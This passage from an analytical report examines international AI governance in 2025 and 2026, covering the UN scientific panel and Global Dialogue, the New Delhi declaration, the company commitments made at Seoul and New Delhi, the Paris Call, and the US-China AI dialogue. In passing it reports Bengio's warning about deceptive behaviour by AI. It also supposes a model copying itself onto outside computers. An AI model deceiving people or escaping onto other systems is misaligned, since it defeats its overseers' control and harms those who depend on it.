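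The panel's two co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, were blunter. Bengio cited growing evidence of deceptive behavior by AI and said science could not guarantee that a more capable system would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Ressa said that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high on the present course. The Paris declaration had contained no such warnings. The UN process had brought severe risks back to governments' attention without American help, although Bengio had given much the same warnings in his earlier report.

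The experts presented their findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. By comparison, 28 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the meeting. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes their selection as an effort to shift influence away from the Western countries that usually dominate such meetings.

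It is unclear how far the United States took part. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* says that all 193 member states participated, which would include the United States. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* puts the number at 163 and does not say which countries were missing or who represented the others. The United States did not lead the meeting, and it had voted against the scientists whose report was on the agenda.

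The co-chairs found four areas where views were converging, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarizes:

- AI holds great promise for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build countries' capacity to use it;
- gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit;
- governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life;
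- no government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of these mentions frontier AI, dangerous capabilities or model testing. Delegates had heard five days earlier that safeguards were falling behind, yet they converged mostly on points about access and rights. The resolution had directed the Dialogue toward development from the start, and most of the countries in the room have no frontier developer to restrain, so the absence of American leadership is a poor explanation for this outcome. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are concentrated mainly in the United States and China. Exclusion may well be the more pressing danger for a government that has none of these.

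### What China proposed

China has directed its AI diplomacy at this majority. Ma Zhaoxu, its executive vice foreign minister, spoke immediately before Kratsios in September 2025 and wanted the UN to have "a central role in global AI governance". He cited the Global AI Governance Initiative that President Xi Jinping announced in 2023 and the General Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, for which China won consensus in 2024. In 2025 China published an action plan and proposed a new international organization for cooperation on AI. Ma also promised 200 training programs on AI and the digital economy for developing countries. Outside the UN, China has AI partnerships with 28 countries.

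Ma said that AI should stay under human control and that major powers should avoid an arms race. This went further on safety than Kratsios had, but it was a principle with no way to check whether countries followed it. Much of the rest served China's commercial interests. Ma attacked "decoupling" and artificial barriers to technology, by which Chinese officials usually mean American export controls. When the Assembly appointed the scientific panel, China's delegate asked the experts to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

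The United States and China differed less in their offers to developing countries than in their speeches. Both promised technology, talked about national sovereignty, and hoped to become the preferred supplier. They disagreed about the UN, where China can usually count on the support of the Group of 77, the large bloc of developing countries with which it negotiates. Neither government proposed a limit on its own companies. China's support for the UN process, like its signature in Paris, is therefore weak evidence that it would accept one.

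### Guterres's deadline

Guterres tried to return the discussion to safety in the last weeks of his term. On 23 November 2026, at a Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, he asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) noted that he had become more vocal about AI as his term neared its end. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another's failures.

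The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common methods for verifying risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. These are close to the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had promised to work on and that the Paris summit dropped. He added that companies building frontier AI should be accountable, just as makers of aircraft and medicines are.

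The Barbados summit showed how differently governments could understand "safety." Its host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The summit's formal text was titled a Call to Action on AI Safety, but Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes it as an appeal for more investment in poorer countries' AI capacity. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country some computing power.

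A Secretary-General can propose a framework but cannot make any government join it. Guterres will leave office long before his deadline, and his successor will inherit a process that the United States has voted against. A binding decision by the Security Council would need American consent, and a treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it.

### Whether this counts as coordination

The UN process does produce some cooperation. It has given governments a common scientific report and a regular meeting, and it may direct money and training to countries that lack them. Abraham and colleagues at RAND concluded that the United States and China would need a shared assessment of the danger before they could avoid a race. A panel with members from every region could contribute to that assessment, and American officials can read its reports even if they oppose the panel.

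Coordination on frontier AI requires the countries able to build the most dangerous systems to hold back because others do. Agreement among the remaining countries cannot bring this about. If 160 governments promised not to train a superintelligence, most would be giving up something they could not do anyway, and American and Chinese developers could carry on as before.

Countries without frontier AI companies have some leverage over countries with them. The European Union's AI Act applies to American developers that sell in Europe, and a larger group of countries with matching rules could set conditions on what those companies offered in their markets. They could not easily control what a company trained or used at home. The US government would also oppose them, since Vice President Vance said in Paris that the United States would not accept tighter foreign rules on its technology companies.

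Coordination skeptics can fairly say that the leading AI power rejected the only forum open to every country. They should be more careful about calling this a failed attempt to limit AI, because the panel can only give advice and the Dialogue is only a place for discussion. Both already had these limits when the United States let the resolution pass.

The first real negotiation is due at the second Dialogue, which will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, will have to seek the "common understandings" that the American delegate called unnecessary in 2025, and they could also bring testing and loss of control back into the discussion. The Assembly can then decide, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, whether to keep the panel and the Dialogue.

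## The New Delhi declaration, company pledges and the Paris Call

Governments adopted an international declaration on AI on 21 February 2026, at the end of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth meeting in the AI summit series. The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed it, a year after both had refused to sign the Paris declaration. The United States had voted against the UN's scientific panel nine days before endorsing the New Delhi declaration.

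The two governments might have become more willing to cooperate, but the wording mostly suggests that the text contained less for them to object to.

### A summit about investment and access

Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment said the summits' focus moved from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to AI's real-world impact in New Delhi. India organized its summit around seven "chakras", or pillars. One was trustworthy AI, and the others were skills, social empowerment, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth.

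The summit brought India large investment pledges. Its electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). The Indian conglomerate Reliance and its telecom arm pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani, another conglomerate, pledged $100 billion for data centers by 2035. Some policymakers told Fortune that the event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

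Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that participants at the summit had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. Much the same had happened in Paris.

The number of endorsers depends on the date. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put it at 88 countries when the summit closed, while Nolan counted 88 countries and international organizations together. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave a total of 91 by 24 February, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The undated list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the final text has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and a UN fund for agriculture.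 These later totals suggest that Nolan was right to include organizations in the original 88.

China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed the text. Governments this hostile to one another could do so because it required almost nothing of them.

### How the text changed after Paris

| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A paragraph on "Trust and Safety" that commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits | A paragraph on "Secure and Trusted AI"; the words "safety" and "risk" appear nowhere in the declaration |
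| Company measures | Notes the voluntary commitments from earlier summits | Recognizes "industry-led voluntary measures" without naming any |
| International frameworks | Supports the UN's AI Dialogue and scientific panel | Refers to "existing international and other initiatives"; no mention of the UN |
| Sovereignty | Open models "in compliance with countries frameworks" | Cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty" |
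| Voluntariness | Nonbinding | Nonbinding, with the word "voluntary" ten times |
| Inclusion and environment | Inclusive AI, and sustainability "for people and the planet" | Neither "inclusive" nor "sustainable"; energy efficiency instead |

The Paris text contained little about safety, and in New Delhi governments also dropped the reference to the earlier safety summits. They agreed that understanding "potential security aspects" remained important and that policy should "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". The only new safety project was the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practices that anyone can choose to use.

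The New Delhi declaration drops the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment that the Americans had reportedly disliked, as well as the support for the UN. Washington therefore seems to have kept roughly the same position while the text changed to suit it.

That does not prove that American negotiators rewrote the declaration. A week and a half before the summit ended, EU governments received a revised draft almost identical to the final version (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). The draft already contained the language on sovereignty and voluntary measures, so nobody added it in a last-minute bargain in New Delhi. Washington may have asked for it earlier, or India may have chosen it as the easiest way to get scores of governments to agree.

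Sovereignty was also popular with people who wanted less American influence. In Paris, governments had said their work rested partly on "policy standards", according to text reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering. By February 2026, many Europeans were more worried about depending on American suppliers, after President Trump's efforts to acquire Greenland. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, told the summit that every organization needed access to "the turn-on and turn-off button" for the AI it used. Bengio told Fortune that countries that no longer trusted a partner should prepare a "Plan B". American officials and Mensch could accept the same clause, although the officials took sovereignty to mean freedom from international rules and Mensch took it to mean freedom from foreign companies.

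Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its reasons for refusing to endorse the Paris declaration in 2025, when it objected that the text was unclear about global governance and weak on national security. The New Delhi declaration has less about both. A British official could reply that the new text doesn't need to be clear about global governance because it proposes none. Still, Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, which gives some support to those who suspected it of following Washington.

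### Kratsios in New Delhi

The day before governments adopted the declaration, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He had told the Security Council the same thing five months earlier.

Kratsios welcomed the summits' shift in theme from safety to action to impact, but doubted that the changes were "much more than cosmetic". He complained that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thought countries had abandoned for decades despite its promise. In his view, a focus on "speculative risks" protected the leading companies and kept developing countries out of the AI economy.

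He did accept some regulation. He wanted national governments to make their own rules for particular uses and industries, and said such rules could help earn public trust. He also announced an industry-led initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Kratsios's speech was consistent with the American endorsement, because the declaration does not govern anything. The endorsement was still a little awkward, since he had warned countries against international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination", and the United States could honor the declaration without changing any policy.

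The Americans put more effort into bilateral business. Kratsios announced new financing for countries that bought American AI, and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers to help them use it. During the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains that Nolan describes as an effort to counter Chinese AI. So the rivalry that the structural reading emphasizes was present in New Delhi, but China and the United States still endorsed the same text. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House told TIME that "full global consensus on how to govern AI is a far cry from reality". She blamed divided geopolitics, intense competition and the drive for more powerful and profitable AI.

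### Did the companies keep their Seoul promises?

One of the Seoul commitments was easy for outsiders to check: each company was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit.

In March 2025, a month after that deadline, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. By then 20 companies had accepted the commitments. The 12 included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. They did not include Samsung, Zhipu.ai or Mistral, the leading AI company in France, which hosted the summit. Most of the companies with the most capable models had thus published a framework, but about two-fifths of the signatories had not.

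Some of the documents were incomplete. xAI published only a draft. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out that the draft covered unspecified future models and did not explain how xAI would choose and apply safeguards. xAI had promised a revised version within three months but missed that deadline as well.

Publishing a framework was also easier than following the other commitments. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of the safety testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The parliamentarians could not penalize the company, but they could cite a written promise, which is roughly the use Ben Garfinkel had expected the commitments to have.

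This record fits none of the three explanations neatly. The structural reading predicts that voluntary commitments will erode as competition grows, and the missed deadlines are some evidence of that. But several American companies published their frameworks in the weeks around the Paris summit, while their own government was urging other countries to worry less about safety. That is hard to reconcile with the political-cycle reading, which predicts that the companies would follow their government's lead. However, one month is too short to show erosion, and a company may have finished most of its framework before the politics changed.

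### The New Delhi company commitments

Companies made a new set of promises in New Delhi, which India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced on 19 February, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). *The Big Picture*, a review of Indian AI policy by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among the participants, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen.

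In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, companies agreed to publish anonymized statistics on how people use their systems, so that governments and researchers could study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also agreed to improve their testing of models in languages and cultural settings that developers tend to neglect, especially in the Global South.

The second promise matters for safety because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language that its developer hardly tested. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) called the promise "clear, albeit nonbinding" and credited it to years of research and advocacy.

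The New Delhi commitments, however, are much weaker than the Seoul ones as measures against severe risk. They contain no risk thresholds and describe no situation in which a company would have to stop. A company could publish excellent usage statistics in 50 languages even if its model helped people make biological weapons. Because the new commitments did not cancel the old ones, they are better described as an addition on a different subject than as a retreat. But the summit's official results do not show any government publicly asking the Seoul signatories to account for what they had done.

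The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune that having any commitments at all was "a good sign". He hoped they would begin a process leading to binding international agreements. France took the next step nine months later, returning to the subject of Seoul.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace, with many participants joining by video. Governments and companies together signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a nonbinding declaration with three main parts.

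- **Evaluation.** The signatories will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They name cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and put them in a shared public collection.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. They will also install mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and when only their own staff are using them. Governments recognize that the law should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage.
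- **Warnings.** The signatories want to share timely information about serious incidents, and governments will offer confidential channels to whistleblowers.

The Paris declaration of February 2025 mentioned neither weapons nor loss of control. In November 2026, by contrast, Macron wrote that AI's rapid progress brought "real risks" to collective security, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The call's signatories listed the Seoul commitments among the foundations of their work.

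France had the same president throughout, so the political-cycle reading cannot explain this reversal. The threat-driven reading predicts such a reversal when leaders become more alarmed. But France has so far returned only to the kind of voluntary text it supported in 2023 and 2024, which is also consistent with the structural reading.

Official versions of the declaration differ in their signatories and slightly in their wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, and notes that the declaration was still open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but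 left out one of the companies, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch version and the host's, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include verification among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian version does not.

If the Dutch list is right, Britain signed the Paris Call and the United States did not. The text deals with cyberattacks and weapons, the kind of security questions that British officials had found missing from the declaration they refused in February 2025. Signing it would support their explanation for that refusal more than their endorsement in New Delhi did.

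The absences matter more than the differences between the lists. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI, which had all accepted the Seoul commitments, are on neither list. These four include one of the three companies that make the most capable public models.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, 2024 | New Delhi commitments, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
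|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Each company sets its own thresholds | Not covered | Covered, without thresholds |
| Stopping | Halt if no safeguard can keep risk below the company's threshold | Not covered | Ability to shut a model down, with no stated trigger |
| Outside evaluation | "As appropriate" | Not covered | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| What companies publish | A safety framework | Anonymized usage statistics | Abilities, limitations and known risks |
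| Who judges compliance | The company | The company | National authorities, where they have set or recognized standards |

Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call was too weak and that its signatories had agreed on no shared risk limits. The text supports this criticism. It sets no deadlines, so nobody will be able to count how many signatories met them, as METR could after Seoul. It requires companies to be able to shut down their models but sets no level of danger at which they must do so.

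The section on warnings is also tentative. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they have not yet created such a mechanism.

The Paris Call goes further than Seoul in one respect. Its signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize, under those authorities' oversight, whereas in Seoul each company judged itself. The strength of this promise depends on each government's standards, and the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based, did not sign. If American authorities set no strict standard, the promise will add little to what these companies must already do at home.

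### Plans for Geneva

The Paris Call was separate from the AI summit series, which will continue in Switzerland. President Guy Parmelin announced this in New Delhi, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The UN's second Global Dialogue will take place in New York seven weeks earlier. The United Arab Emirates will host the next summit in the series in 2028.

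Parmelin wanted the Geneva summit to focus on international law and build commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. He urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers would not control AI governance. His position was nearly the opposite of the one Kratsios took at the same summit.

The plans that followed were more cautious. In August 2026 the Swiss government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and set two priorities, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for everyone and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The government put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying them out. Safety is again one of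 a host's main aims, but neither priority commits the Swiss to seek the global rules that Parmelin had described or to revive the risk thresholds that governments promised in Seoul.

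## US-China talks and the shift in American policy in 2026

Neither the United States nor China joined the Paris Call in November 2026, but by then President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping had discussed AI at two summits that year and were about to hold a third. Their meetings in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen led to a dialogue between the two governments, a planned channel for reporting AI incidents and, according to American officials, an understanding about AI in war, but they produced no binding limits.

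Bilateral talks avoid some of the difficulties of the UN and the AI summit series. Only two governments have to agree, and companies in their countries build the most capable models. American officials who reject global governance have also been willing to take part. The talks also offer an early test of the political-cycle reading of the 2025 retreat, because Washington began them under the same president.

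### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first American president to do so in nine years, according to Fudan University (2026). On the flight home he told reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. Asked what kind, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time," according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). The two countries shared no standard guardrails, and the summit ended without a signed text on AI, The Next Web reported.

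On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, confirmed that the US and Chinese leaders had agreed on a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). It would be the first since Biden's officials met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in 2024.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrow purpose for the US-China talks. He told CNBC that the two sides would work on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported. He also said he did not want to stifle innovation, according to Gizmodo.

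Misuse of AI by nonstate actors was an easy place for rivals to start. If terrorists or criminals could misuse a Chinese model against American targets, or the reverse, each country would be safer if the other guarded its models well, and neither would fall behind by guarding its own. But several Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, and a government cannot keep a model from terrorists once anyone can download it. A serious agreement on nonstate actors would therefore have to address the release of open weights, which has helped Chinese companies compete.

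Distrust was high on the American side. In a White House memo, Kratsios alleged that Chinese groups were stealing the most advanced American AI on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Semafor found that even Americans who favored a channel for talks were wary of trusting China, while others thought talks could backfire. The disagreement did not follow party lines.

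### New York in September

By July, officials were planning to hold the first session in September, with Bessent leading the American side, according to a Reuters report cited in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told Reuters that a first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problem. He thought the two sides might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model.

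Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan on 20 September. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, and presented this as a way to communicate, not as a treaty. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) also cites a Nikkei report that the Americans planned to ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

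Greer kept export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of the talks, although Beijing had consistently wanted to reopen that subject. Li called the discussions "not bad", but Chinese officials did not immediately say whether they accepted the alert system. Three days before the meeting, PBS News published *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), whose headline added that the two countries "each see the other as the problem."

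### What the two governments announced in Washington

Trump lowered expectations on the morning of 24 September, the day he was to receive Xi at the White House. He wrote that super intelligence (SI), his name for AI, would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He added that this was China's position too.

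Xi took a slightly different tone, saying that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) took this as a sign of some openness to boundaries. Chinese diplomats had already put forward the same principle at the UN, and Xi attached no measures to it.

The White House published the results late the next evening in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI. Xinhua published China's official list of outcomes in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

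| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
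| New terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of a new term |

The passages on the dialogue and the channel match almost word for word, so officials probably settled the wording together. The accounts conflict in the last row. The White House said Xi had agreed to Trump's new name for the technology, but Chinese officials kept writing "AI". Xi may have agreed only out of politeness, or the White House may have exaggerated. In either case, a claim that the two leaders agreed on something is more reliable when both governments have published it.

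AI was seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, between cooperation against illegal drugs and the lease of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo. The Associated Press found no major breakthroughs in the summit (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). But Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the agency that working-level talks and ways to manage crises could make relations more durable than personal diplomacy would. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

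### What the incident channel lacks

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone," but that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The fact sheet does not define an incident, as *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also points out. Bessent said in New York that an incident should be serious enough to count as a national security event, but neither government's description of the channel includes that test.

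Definitions matter here because reporting an incident can give a rival sensitive information. Suppose a Chinese developer discovered that one of its models had copied itself onto outside computers. A quick warning would help Americans defend their networks, but Washington would also learn how capable the model was and that the developer's security had failed. Without an agreed list of reportable events, officials in Beijing could decide that this one did not qualify, and American officials could do the same after an accident at an American company.

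Each government's text describes the channel in a single sentence, which doesn't specify an office to staff it or a deadline for a warning. Neither text defines a frontier model, though Triolo had thought that modest result was possible. The texts also don't include risk thresholds or inspections.

Even without these things, a regular exchange of views on risk could help Washington and Beijing reach the shared assessment that Abraham and colleagues thought they needed. But in an assurance game, each side also needs confidence that the other is holding back. The incident channel cannot provide that confidence, because neither country has promised to hold back on anything.

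### Shenzhen in November

Bessent gave more detail in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue would also help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned that the countries should have "no illusions" about their differences.

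The exchange on testing could be the most practical part of this plan. China is outside the international network of testing institutes, so the bilateral dialogue would give each country's officials a way to learn how the other's evaluators work. If the two countries ever agreed on a risk threshold, they would need tests they both trusted to tell whether a model had crossed it.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump said afterward that they thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo Finance attributes these remarks to an NBC interview, which may be a mistake. Reuters reported similar remarks from a Fox News interview, according to News Made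 Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety rules* (2026), and the White House's *ICYMI* (2026) also promoted a Fox interview from Shenzhen.

The Chinese embassy's account of the meeting was milder. It said Xi called for closer communication and coordination to prevent AI security risks, but it described no specific rules, News Made Clear reported. The next day Trump went further, telling a White House press conference that he and Xi had agreed to develop joint guardrails, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (Ordoñez, 2026) found little of substance in what Trump told reporters about the trip.

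It is unclear whether officials held the separate dialogue session that both governments had scheduled for November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and press accounts of that meeting are about the presidents' own conversation.

Bessent also told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans would have a part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI would not act on its own in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) is based only on his account.

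If Chinese officials confirm it, the agreement would go well beyond Biden and Xi's 2024 statement in Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Armed forces might use AI to choose targets or coordinate drones long before they give it a role in nuclear command. But in the same interview, Bessent first spoke of any military decision and later said only that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The weaker version would allow a general to approve an offensive and leave thousands of later decisions to software.

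Either version would be hard to check. An inspector can count missiles, but would struggle to tell whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation. That could make the pledge easy to accept, since neither government would have to open its command systems to the other.

### New chip restrictions in the same week

On 16 November, the US Department of Commerce announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule covers chips in data centers outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Operators need a license to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

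Chinese developers had been renting chips that they could not import. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. The restriction, which has legal force, could therefore slow frontier AI in China, while none of the bilateral statements would. But Washington imposed it alone, on a competitor, and American developers could continue as before.

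Bessent said the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. A Chinese official could reasonably find the agreement hard to separate from competition, since American negotiators were asking China to discuss shared risks while tightening the controls that Chinese diplomats had long opposed. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding and a brief hug between the presidents, but no settlement of the dispute over AI chips.

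The export controls could make a later agreement easier or harder to verify. Treaty plans such as the one by Scher and colleagues rely on tracking chips, and licensing rules help American officials learn where chips are and who uses them. But the controls also give China another reason to make its own chips. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy with a license, because China was trying to develop its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. Once it catches up, inspectors verifying an agreement would also need access to Chinese chip factories.

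Kratsios set a different limit on the talks. According to Stan, he wrote after the Washington summit that the United States was committed to dialogue on superintelligence, but that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He rejected any "globalist scheme of control". He had taken the same position at the UN a year earlier, but now he made room for bilateral talks. The administration had also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

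### How far Trump changed his mind

Trump's statements on AI shifted several times during 2026. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) covers his speech to the other APEC leaders in Shenzhen.

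| Date in 2026 | Occasion | Trump's position |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | Flight from Beijing | Discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" |
| 14 September | Remarks ten days before Xi's visit | Fears of human extinction are a "hoax" |
| 24 September | Social media post | Leave SI "exactly where it is" |
| Early November | Remarks two weeks before Shenzhen | "I don't mind guardrails", within limits |
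| 19 November | Speech to APEC leaders | "We oppose any form of robust regulation" |
| 19 November | Interview in Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails" are good to have |
| 20 November | White House press conference | He and Xi will develop joint guardrails |

Trump's two statements from 19 November were about different things, which explains their apparent inconsistency. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes the regulation he opposed as global, whereas in the interview he was discussing an arrangement with one other country that he could help to shape. Even in the APEC speech he said that AI's harmful aspects needed careful management, which he would have had little reason to say if he still thought the danger was imaginary.

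He also became more flexible about domestic AI regulation. News Made Clear reported that, when asked about working with Democrats, he said he would not veto reasonable safeguards but objected to measures that would destroy trillions of dollars in value.

Trump's shift within ten weeks counts against the political-cycle reading, which predicts little change while the same government remains in office, but only partly. He had been open to guardrails in May, four months before the "hoax" remark, so the September statements may have been the exception. His administration also rejected international rules throughout. It changed in its willingness to talk to China about risk and in its treatment of American companies.

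### Why Washington moved

American officials have publicly given one explanation, that dangerous capabilities might reach terrorists, criminals or hackers, or cause a misunderstanding between the two countries. Bessent gave versions of it from May to November. It is the best-documented motive, although officials do not always state all their reasons.

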